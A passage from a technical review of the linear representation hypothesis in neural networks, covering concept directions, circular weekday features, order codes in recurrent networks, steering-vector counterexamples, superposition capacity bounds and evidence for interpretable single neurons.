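Yang and colleagues next tested the attenuation law in DINOv3, an image model from Meta, and Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google. Both models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. In one block at a time, the researchers replaced only GELU with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and recorded the activations just after the block. In DINOv3, the score for shape rose or stayed the same in all 24 layers. The unmodified model's score also increased with depth.

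For Gemma, they used 18 bilingual concepts, such as English–Spanish, each with 80 pairs of translated words. They modified only the last block. To test transfer, they fitted a probe on 40 of the word pairs and applied it to the other 40.

| Average over 18 concepts | Original | With the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction score | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Probe accuracy on new words | 94.4% | 95.3% |

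The score rose for all 18 concepts. Probe accuracy improved or stayed the same for all but French–Spanish, where it fell from 85.0% to 83.8%.

The gain in accuracy is small. Each test set has 80 words, so an improvement of one percentage point is less than one extra word per concept, and the decline for French–Spanish is a single word. The concepts also overlap, as 15 of the 18 involve English. The consistent rise in the score is better evidence, but the theorem compares the two sides of $\phi$ within one very wide layer, whereas this experiment measures the residual stream after a whole block. A comparison with a change of similar size that doesn't make the block linear would show whether linearity is what matters.

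Gemma's score is only 0.207 despite the 94% accuracy, probably because the score compares individual word pairs, and the two words in each pair differ in ways specific to that pair as well as in language. If these pair-specific differences are independent, the average difference over 40 pairs has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the shared direction. A probe can therefore find a good direction even though no single pair points along it. The score in the theory compares class averages, so Gemma's 0.207 isn't comparable with the 0.43 in the worked example.

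Other evidence from language models suggests that directions can vary a lot with context. For each of many concepts, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) compares the directions that most promote the concept in eight neutral contexts. Between contexts, these directions kept only 10% to 40% of their alignment, and in early layers they were nearly perpendicular. However, the direction that most promotes a concept in a particular context needn't match the difference between activations with and without the concept. A shared direction could also still promote the concept in all the contexts without being the best in any.

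### When the assumptions fail

Yang and colleagues used simulations to test the assumption that the read-out is optimal at every step of training. They trained a network with 20 inputs and four hidden neurons, once with the optimal read-out and once with a read-out that started at zero and learned at the same rate as the hidden layer. The scores and losses of the two runs were similar late in training but differed early on, when the run with the optimal read-out had a peak in its score. They conclude that the assumption poorly describes the first steps of training.

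This matters because the temporary near-perfect alignment occurs before training has finished. But the effect of small initial weights also appeared in the ResNets, whose read-outs were trained in the ordinary way. The result for the final score is even better supported, because the argument that each layer multiplies the noise ratio by the same factor does not depend on an optimal read-out. It also applies to an ordinary linear network that fits its targets with balanced layers.

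Two-factor symmetry is harder to relax. It requires the four classes to be equally common and the effects of shape, colour and interaction to be perpendicular. Many pairs of concepts in text don't meet these conditions. For example, formal and informal French aren't equally common, and formality may change the wording more in one language than in another. Without symmetry, the modes mix and the exact solution no longer applies. The ResNet experiments suggest that the trends hold under moderate violations, but those experiments used balanced classes and specially designed labels. The theory also covers only two concepts at a time, while the theorem on global minima allows any number.

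Only the nonlinear results require infinite width, and the more doubtful part of that assumption is that the neurons' weighted sums are normally distributed. In a linear network, every neuron undergoes the same transformation, so weighted sums that start out normally distributed remain so. Alleman and colleagues showed that ReLU neurons with different initial weights learn from different inputs, which can make the distribution less normal as training goes on. The attenuation law should therefore be most reliable early in training and in lazy networks, and least reliable where neurons specialize in single concepts. The nonlinear theory covers only one hidden layer, and Yang and colleagues list deep nonlinear networks as an open problem.

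### Parallel directions in brains

Neuroscientists measured this kind of alignment before doing so became common in language model research. At the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Marcus Benna and colleagues described representations that encode several abstract variables at once and let an animal apply what it has learned to new cases. They found such representations in the prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex and hippocampus of monkeys, and in a simulated network trained by gradient descent. The review *Neural population geometry* (2021) notes that these representations don't simply discard information about the other variables.

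Yang and colleagues predicted from their depth result that later visual areas would have higher scores. They analysed recordings from two macaques that had viewed boats, tables, fruits and animals, categories that vary in two concepts, being natural and having limbs. For each concept, the score was about 0.68 higher in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) than in V4, an earlier area. Probes for limbs transferred with 60% accuracy in IT and 37% in V4, and probes for naturalness with 66% and 39%. The V4 figures are below chance, which is consistent with a negative score. Many theories of vision would also predict more consistent concepts in later areas, so this result only weakly supports a law about linear networks.

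In the most relevant experiment, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons from the start of learning, as two macaques learned that the XOR of a colour and a shape predicted a reward (*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*). Early on, neurons responded to random mixtures of colour, shape and XOR, and a linear decoder could read all three. With learning, colour and shape became harder to decode, while the XOR remained as easy to decode. By the last stage, the neurons' selectivity was closer than expected by chance to a model in which neurons respond only to the XOR.

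In that model, a shape decoder trained on blue objects does worse than chance on green ones, because the direction from one shape to the other reverses when the colour changes. Only the XOR of colour and shape matters for this task, so their separate effects are noise. When Wójcik and colleagues introduced new stimuli that followed the same rule, activity for the new and familiar stimuli lined up along a shared axis. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* suggests that animals develop consistent directions for many variables because they do many different things. The macaques in Wójcik and colleagues' study were learning a single rule, and the variable that predicted the reward came to have a consistent direction.

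## The view that directions are only an approximation

All the explanations so far assume that training usually turns concepts into directions. Sceptics accept that many concepts can be read with weighted sums and that adding a vector can steer a model, but they doubt that networks represent information this way in general. Their mildest counterexamples are concepts that need two dimensions instead of one. The most serious are experiments in which vectors with the same direction but different lengths have unrelated effects.

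### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features can't be measured along a single line. Two ordinary features together also span a plane, so they needed a rule for telling such a pair from a truly two-dimensional feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. Points on a circle don't split into independent parts, because when one coordinate is at its maximum, the other must be zero. Real features rarely meet these definitions exactly, so they measure how close each feature comes to being reducible.

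Engels et al. (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a long list. A feature that fills a plane takes up many vectors with similar directions, so they grouped similar vectors into clusters and scored the clusters. In GPT-2, the clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. They found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and couldn't say whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

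To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle. They replaced that point with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points across the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

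The circle evidently carries the information that later layers need, but having it isn't enough to do the calculation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, about as many as it would get by guessing.

### What a weighted sum can read from a circle

Suppose the seven days lie at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, and a read-out uses Monday's coordinates as its weights. The weighted sum is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. With one such sum for each day, the largest identifies the day at any distance from the centre. A single sum with a threshold can pick out consecutive days, such as the weekend, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday together, because a straight line crosses a circle at most twice.

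Circles therefore refute the claim that every feature occupies one dimension, but not additivity. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum

$$x=\sum_i V_if_i,$$

where $f_i$ is a short list of numbers giving the value of feature $i$, and the columns of the matrix $V_i$ span that feature's own subspace. If every list has one entry, this is the original hypothesis. Olah's 2024 note, which separated additivity from one-dimensionality, came out of the discussion that followed an early version of their paper, and they agree with it. In GPT-2, the strength of a feature also appears as distance from the centre of the circle, as "intensity as scaling" requires.

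Without a limit on how many dimensions a feature may have, the revised hypothesis excludes very little, since a whole layer with 4,000 dimensions could count as a single feature.

Steering also becomes harder. On the way from Monday to Thursday, a straight line passes close to the centre of the circle, and at its midpoint the distance from the centre has fallen to 22% of normal. A path along the circle keeps its distance but passes Tuesday and Wednesday. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a general theory of such shapes. They call a curve or surface of this kind a representation manifold, and relate its geometry to the structure of the feature behind it, such as the order of the days. (Co-occurrence statistics, as Karkada and colleagues showed, can produce such curves without any calculation on them.)

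### Adding months as numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate August half a turn, as a model that represents months on a circle could.

The evidence comes from copying part of the activation at the last token from one prompt to another. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" from a middle layer into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of a month question into an addition prompt, the model answered with the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never with a month. Even copying from "twenty months after October", which the model often got wrong, frequently produced 30, so the model had done the addition but failed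 to convert the sum into a month.

Most of this addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24% without them, but was still 86% when they were the only neurons active in that layer's feedforward block. At the last token, a circular layout of the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

These results limit what the interventions on weekday circles can show. Later layers can read the month in the question from a circle, so changing the circle will change the answer even if the model never rotates anything. But the results don't restore the one-dimensional hypothesis, because Llama represents the sum itself on several circles, with periods such as 5, 10 and 20. The number 14 is at 288° on the circle of period 5, 144° on that of period 10 and 252° on that of period 20. Feucht and colleagues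 could change the model's answers by changing these angles, although they had to enlarge the circles tenfold. They studied one model and only questions that require addition, so other models may calculate differently.

### Seven spokes or a continuous ring

It's also unclear whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, as if the angle represented the time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this interpretation, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

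They moved the activation at the weekday's name around a smooth curve through the seven days and recorded the effect on the output. In layer 2, equal steps hardly changed the output near each day but changed it a lot in between. The response was smoother in layer 28, but that layer is close to the output, so a gradual change in the activation translates fairly directly into a gradual change in the scores for words. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from each day, forming the spokes mentioned in the title.

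Clock times shifted the days' angles by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation halfway to the next day, the model's prediction of an hour ("The train leaves on Wednesday at around") changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model had a direction for time of day, but it was almost perpendicular to the circle.

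When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation stayed near one of the two spokes, but 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt was unambiguous. This is what Olah's "intensity as scaling" predicts for an ambiguous reference to a day. The representations of the two days were not simply added, because an even mixture of Monday and Wednesday would then have pointed exactly at Tuesday.

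If this is right, we could describe the weekdays as seven one-dimensional features that share a plane, with at most one strongly active at a time. The standard counterexample would then be quite close to the original hypothesis. The sensitivity measurements are weaker evidence for this description than the tests with clock times, because the model's scores for the names of weekdays account for a good part of the sevenfold pattern. Weekdays are also discrete, and a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, may well have a continuous representation.

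### Order stored as size

In the next counterexample, features don't have subspaces of their own. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a network that reads a sequence one token at a time and stores its memory in a single vector. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and repeat them in order. The two smallest, with 48 and 64 neurons, repeated 95% and 97% of the sequences perfectly.

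A plain sum of token vectors loses the order, as in Zhang and McCoy's example of the sequence 2, 1, 7. The small GRUs kept the order by adding each token at a different scale. The gates that admit new input closed gradually, so that later tokens entered the memory more weakly. Suppose "2" has the vector (1, 0), "1" has (0, 1) and "7" has (−1, −1), and that the scales for the three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The memory for 2, 1, 7 is then

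$$1\cdot(1,0)+0.1\cdot(0,1)+0.01\cdot(-1,-1)=(0.99,\ 0.09).$$

For 2, 7, 1 it would be (0.90, −0.09), so the order is no longer lost. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token whose vector best matches the memory, as measured by the inner product. It then receives that token as its next input, subtracts the token's vector at the appropriate scale, and goes on to the next one:

| Memory | Match with "2" | Match with "1" | Match with "7" | Output |
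|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.09) | 0.99 | 0.09 | −1.08 | 2 |
| (−0.01, 0.09) | −0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 | 1 |
| (−0.01, −0.01) | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 7 |

No weighted sum can recover the second token from the original memory. To detect a 1 in second place, the sum has to give "1" a higher score than "7". But the first token counts ten times as much as the second, so the sequence 1, 7, 2 will then score higher than 7, 1, 2, even though only 7, 1, 2 has a 1 in second place. Csordás and colleagues compare such codes to an onion, because one has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

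They tested several possible codes by editing the memory so that the network would repeat a different token at a chosen position. The table gives the share of successful edits under each assumption about the code.

| Neurons | A subspace for each position | A subspace for each pair of neighbours | A scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
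| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last column alone is weak evidence for an onion code, because edits based on scale also worked in large networks that keep each position in a separate subspace. The case for an onion code in the small networks depends on both linear alternatives having failed there. Also, in the 64-neuron network, even non-linear probes failed to read the whole sequence at once, while probes that removed one token at a time succeeded.

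The code a network learns seems to depend on how many neurons it has relative to the number of combinations of token and position it must represent. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, and the simplest linear code, with a subspace for each position, worked well only in the networks with 512 neurons or more. Zhang and McCoy trained recurrent networks with 256 neurons to copy or reverse six tokens from a set of 20, which makes only 120 combinations. A code that adds up a vector for each token in its position could replace these networks' own memory almost without error.

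The onion code is a counterexample to Smith's strong form of the hypothesis, on which every feature is a direction, but not to his weak form. It has one of Olah's two properties, composition as addition, because the memory is still a sum of vectors. It lacks the other, intensity as scaling, because a longer vector means an earlier position and not a stronger feature. Olah attached great importance to such cases, writing that "it's back to the drawing board" if representations turned out not to be linear in his sense.

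This may not matter much for language models. An onion code is good for retrieving items in a fixed order, but it doesn't let a network look up any item at any time, as Csordás and colleagues point out. A transformer can use attention to look back at earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack a sequence into one vector. But large models also have to fit many features into a limited number of neurons, and superposition may not be their only way of doing so.

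Larger models provide some indirect evidence. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder that finds one feature, subtracts it from the activation and looks for the next in what remains. Applied to a model of images and text, it found meaningful features that standard sparse autoencoders missed. This suggests that some useful features can be found only after others have been removed, but it doesn't show that the model itself reads features by removing them one at a time.

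### One vector with four effects

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, wanted counterexamples in widely used language models and for the kinds of goals people steer models towards in practice. One of his four tasks was to make a model respond in a negative tone, as judged by another language model, to prompts such as a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop.

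He found steering vectors by gradient descent. He kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector to raise the probability of example responses that show the desired behaviour. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence discouraged large changes in the model's output distribution. In the first experiment, he trained a single vector $v$ together with four numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_4$. Adding $\alpha_1v$ to the activations steered the model towards only the first task, adding $\alpha_2v$ steered it towards only the second, and so on. In the second, he found two vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

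If the vectors count as features, the first result contradicts the idea that intensity is scaling, since a longer vector should mean more of the same thing. The second result contradicts the idea that composition is addition, since the sum should produce both behaviours.

Ordinary neurons can easily produce such effects. Let $\alpha$ be the length of the added vector, and consider three ReLU neurons combined as

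$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha-3).$$

This is zero up to $\alpha=1$, rises to 1 at $\alpha=2$ and returns to zero at $\alpha=3$. Three more neurons, with thresholds at 4, 5 and 6, together respond only around $\alpha=5$ and can trigger a different behaviour. For the second experiment, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the amounts of the two vectors. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ responds to the first vector alone, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ to the second alone, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ to both together.

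It is surprising that suitable vectors exist, since nobody trained the language models to respond in this way. It may be less surprising given that a steering vector in a layer with 4,000 neurons has 4,000 adjustable numbers and is trained to produce only four behaviours at four lengths.

Hewitt acknowledges that his experiments, too, don't rule out the weak form of the hypothesis, that some directions behave linearly. He thinks it is false, however, that linearity is dependable enough to guide work on interpreting models and making them safe. That claim matters more in practice than the weak form, and researchers can test it, unlike the weak form, by measuring how often methods that rely on linearity fail.

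### Whether optimized vectors count

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. Olah's two properties describe the activations that a model produces when it reads text, and an optimized vector may produce activations that no text would. In that case, the experiments show how the model reacts to strange inputs, but they are weak evidence of how it represents concepts. This objection doesn't apply to the onion code, because the GRUs learned it in training, but those networks were tiny.

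Hewitt anticipates and rejects this objection. He sees no reason to consider the usual alternatives, such as the difference between average activations with and without a concept, more natural. Averages are odd objects in spaces with thousands of dimensions, and optimized vectors steer better and degrade the text less. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples. He grants that this may be possible.

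Part of his answer is convincing. Many people cite successful steering as evidence for the hypothesis, even though the vectors they add may also take activations outside their normal range. If such experiments can be evidence for linear representations, they can also be evidence against them.

A vector that steers better isn't necessarily a better description of what the model does on its own. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many different vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. For example, adding a component that later layers ignore doesn't change a steering vector's effect. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone which vector, if any, the model uses. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. For each of four steering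 methods and five layers, the feature for the right concept was among the vector's top 20 components at most 0.4% of the time. The steering vectors, the autoencoder's features, or both must therefore be poor guides to the model's own concepts.

Park and colleagues' input-side direction already provides a reasonable definition of "natural". By this standard, Hewitt's vector is a direction for negative tone only if ordinary texts that differ just in tone differ along it, and there is no particular reason to expect this of a vector found by optimization. The standard also seems to matter for steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that vectors computed from examples steer more effectively when the differences between paired activations point in similar directions, and that steering is unreliable when they don't.

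Even if this definition excludes Hewitt's vectors, it defends the hypothesis only as a description of ordinary activations. Anyone who adds a vector to a running model still can't assume that doubling the vector will double its effect, or that two vectors added together will each have the effect they had separately.

### Tests on ordinary activations

The most direct test would be to measure where ordinary texts fall along Hewitt's vector. If the model itself uses length along $v$ to distinguish the four tasks, ordinary texts with a negative tone should lie around one position on that line, and texts that match the other tasks around other positions. Moving an activation from one position to another should also switch the behaviour. If the effect is a by-product of optimization, ordinary texts will rarely reach these positions, or their positions will be unrelated to the tasks.

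One could also repeat the optimization while penalizing activations that a classifier can distinguish from ordinary ones. If a single vector can still steer towards four tasks, the objection about naturalness becomes much weaker. This test would require a classifier that reliably detects unusual activations.

Researchers can use the interaction term from Yang and colleagues' analysis to test, without any steering, whether concepts combine by addition. They would collect French and English texts, some negative and some positive in tone, and average the activations for each of the four combinations. If the two concepts simply add, the interaction is zero, and adding the average vectors for "French" and "negative" to a neutral English prompt should produce negative French text. If the interaction is small but the added vectors still produce something unrelated, the problem is in how later layers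 respond to them, not in how the model represents the two concepts.

Gupta and colleagues did something close to this for weekdays in ordinary web text. They took 16-token excerpts that ended in a weekday and made seven versions of each, changing only the day. Activations for the same day varied widely between excerpts, with a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Subtracting each excerpt's average over its seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius. In squared terms, a shift common to all seven days accounts for about seven-eighths of the variation, and the interaction between the day and its context accounts for the rest. Addition is a good approximation in this plane of this model, but it is not exact.

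## Whether a layer has room for enough readable directions

Even if concepts combine by addition, each needs its own direction. A layer with 4,000 neurons has room for only 4,000 exactly perpendicular directions, and a large language model seems to represent far more people, places, idioms and programming libraries than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. It is less obvious that features stored this way can still be read with weighted sums.

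### Two features on one neuron

Suppose a layer has a single neuron and must store two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with values between 0 and 1. It can store $h=x_1-x_2$, and the next layer can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. These outputs equal $x_1$ and $x_2$ if at most one feature is active, but if both features equal 1, they cancel and both outputs are 0.

Whether two features should share a neuron depends on how often they occur together. Suppose each is independently active with probability $p$ and, when active, takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average squared error is $p^2/3$ if the features share the neuron. If one feature gets the neuron to itself and the network always guesses the average for the other, the error is $p/3-p^2/4$. Sharing gives the smaller error when $p$ is below 4/7. At $p=0.1$, the error is about 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without,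 a factor of about nine.

Elhage and colleagues trained a slightly larger version of this toy model in 2022. Their network used a matrix to compress a list of features into fewer numbers. To rebuild the list, it multiplied those numbers by the transpose of the same matrix, added a constant for each feature and applied a ReLU. With five features and two neurons, the number of features it stored depended on sparsity, the share of the time that a feature is zero. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

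If one feature in the pentagon is active at strength 1, its own read-out is 1, its two neighbours' read-outs are 0.31 and the other two are −0.81. Adding a constant of −0.31 and then applying a ReLU removes all the false signals. But if two features that aren't neighbours are active at strength 1, each has a read-out of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has 0.62. After the constant and the ReLU, both active features have a read-out of zero and only the inactive one is positive. The unwanted effect of one feature on another's read-out is called interference, and superposition works only if harmful combinations of active features are rare.

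Larger layers have room for many more directions. A standard bound, based on drawing directions at random, guarantees that 4,000 dimensions can hold about 22,000 directions whose cosine similarities with each other are all below 0.1. With 8,000 dimensions, the guaranteed number is about 485 million, because doubling the dimensions squares it.

### Storing features costs less than reading them

Small cosines between pairs aren't enough if many features are active at once, because their interference adds up. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, presented at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng calculate how many neurons a layer needs for its features to be both additive and readable. Additivity, which they call linear representation, means that the activation is a sum

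$$h=\sum_{j=1}^m z_ja_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $a_j$ its representation vector. Readability, or linear accessibility, means that each feature also has a probe vector $b_i$ whose weighted sum recovers its value:

$$b_i\cdot h=z_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j)\approx z_i.$$

The last sum is the interference. At most $k$ of the $m$ features are active in any one input, with values between −1 and 1. The error must stay below a tolerance $\epsilon$ for every possible combination.

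If features don't have to be read linearly, recovering them is the classical problem of compressed sensing, and about $k\log(m/k)$ neurons are enough. The decoder searches for the list of feature values with the smallest total size that adds up to the observed activation. It considers all the features jointly, so one feature can explain away the apparent presence of another. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) builds this approach into its definition of the hypothesis, which requires a sparse list of features and a well-behaved matrix, and relies on compressed sensing to recover the features. A network might satisfy that definition even if linear probes failed on some inputs.

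A linear probe can't correct for interference from other active features, so the interference must be small. Garg and colleagues prove that about $k^2\log m$ neurons are enough. They choose each feature's vector $a_i$ at random and also use it as the probe for that feature. If all the overlaps between these vectors are below $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ active features cause a total error of at most $\epsilon$. The number of dimensions needed to keep the overlaps that small grows as $(k/\epsilon)^2$, which is where the $k^2$ comes from.

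They also prove that no cleverer arrangement does much better. Put all the products $b_i\cdot a_j$ into an $m\times m$ table. The table has rank at most $d$, the number of neurons, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. A theorem by Noga Alon says that a table like this must have a large off-diagonal entry if its rank is too low. The rest of the proof turns one large entry into many, and it's easiest to follow with numbers, say $m=1{,}000{,}000$ and $k=20$:

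1. If $d$ is too small, Alon's theorem applies to every subset of about 12,000 features, so each subset contains a pair that interferes by more than $\epsilon/20$.
2. By Turán's theorem on graphs, interfering pairs must then be so common that some probe picks up this much interference from at least 40 features.
3. At least 20 of those 40 push the probe in the same direction.
4. An input in which exactly these 20 are active produces an error above $\epsilon$, which breaks the requirement.

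The resulting minimum is of order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk$, or about 1,440 in this example if one ignores constants. The table compares the other bounds on the same basis, with natural logarithms. (The middle row is a later result, discussed below.)

| Decoder | Order of growth | 20 active features | 100 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, every input | $k\log(m/k)$ | 220 | 920 |
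| Linear, nearly every input | $k\log m$ | 280 | 1,400 |
| Linear, every input | $k^2\log m$ | 5,500 | 138,000 |

The number of neurons needed depends mainly on how many features are active at once. It grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a layer can store exponentially many. The constants also matter, because for an error below 0.5 the random construction in the proof guarantees success only with about 88,000 neurons, not 5,500. The theorem is therefore best used to compare the decoders, not to decide whether a particular model has enough neurons.

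### Nearly perpendicular to what?

A feature's probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of other features, but the bounds don't require those representation vectors to be nearly perpendicular to one another. They can overlap a great deal, although superposition is usually described as a set of nearly perpendicular feature directions. Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. The probe vectors (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" still read both features without error.

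The same construction works on a large scale. Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular vectors, then add three times one fixed vector to all the representation vectors and three times another to all the probe vectors. The representation vectors of any two features then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while a feature's own representation and probe vectors have a similarity of only about 0.1. The layer remains readable, but with a larger constant. Requiring all the vectors to have a length close to 1 rules out such arrangements, because each feature's two vectors must then nearly coincide and the vectors of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

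So we can learn little about whether features are readable from the angles between steering vectors, which act as representation vectors. This is a second reason not to rely on the near-perpendicular concepts that Park and colleagues reported, which were already weak evidence because random vectors are also nearly perpendicular.

### Why a network would pay for readability

If non-linear decoding needs so many fewer neurons, we need to explain why linear probes work at all. Elhage and colleagues' explanation, mentioned in the section on prediction, is that later layers begin with linear maps, which makes linear codes easy for them to use.

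Garg and colleagues give this some theoretical support. They show that their lower bound still holds if the features are simply on or off and the decoder may add a constant and apply a ReLU to its weighted sum. A neuron does the same computation, so the bound applies to it as well as to a linear probe. If a single neuron in the next layer has to use a feature, the previous layer has to make that feature linearly readable.

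A layer doesn't have to make all of its features readable for the next one. Garg and colleagues note that a next layer with $d_2$ neurons amounts to only $d_2$ probes, so it can't be extracting a million features separately. However, limiting the requirement to 16,000 features lowers the estimate for 20 active features only from 5,500 to about 3,900. The bounds also don't rule out a more compact code that two or three layers decode together. Garg and colleagues leave such decoders as an open problem.

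Another answer is that readability requires fewer neurons than the quadratic bound suggests. That bound applies when the guarantee must hold for every combination of active features, including the one that interferes most with a given probe. With random directions, the interference from most combinations partly cancels. Interference from 20 features is typically about $\sqrt{20/d}$, whereas in the worst case it grows in proportion to the number of features. Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that about $k\log m$ neurons are enough if the guarantee has to hold only with high probability for a given combination.

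A rough calculation suggests that 3,100 neurons would keep a million read-outs within 0.5 of their true values on 99% of inputs with 20 active features. Guaranteeing the same accuracy on all inputs took 88,000 neurons. The smaller figure is probably the more relevant bound, because occasional mistakes on strange combinations of concepts do little harm to a language model's performance. By that bound, linear read-outs need hardly more neurons than non-linear ones.

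Real features don't occur in random combinations, however. Ordinary text could be closer to the worst case than a random draw if features that tend to appear together have overlapping directions, or further from it if only features that never appear together overlap.

### Neurons that seem to have one job

Much of the original evidence for superposition came from polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. A famous one, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. In the four-shapes layer from the opening section, for example, both neurons mix shape and colour, but there is no superposition because the two neurons store only two features, along exactly perpendicular directions.

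In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic examples used as evidence. In one, from InceptionV1, an early image classifier, a car feature appeared to spread across a set of dog neurons, and later neurons appeared to read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

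He also retrained the network with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. Its size and data stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of one type of car. This counts against superposition, at least in image classifiers, because superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated things.

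For language models, Cammarata's evidence is more preliminary. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes many apparent mixtures to gradual growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how far one looks into weak activations, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

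Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject–verb agreement. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to the Goodfire essay that Cammarata co-wrote. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one clearly dominant role, though some were polysemantic.

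In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron contributes rather than which inputs activate it. In a transformer, each neuron in a feedforward block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated kinds of question, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the Gospel of John.

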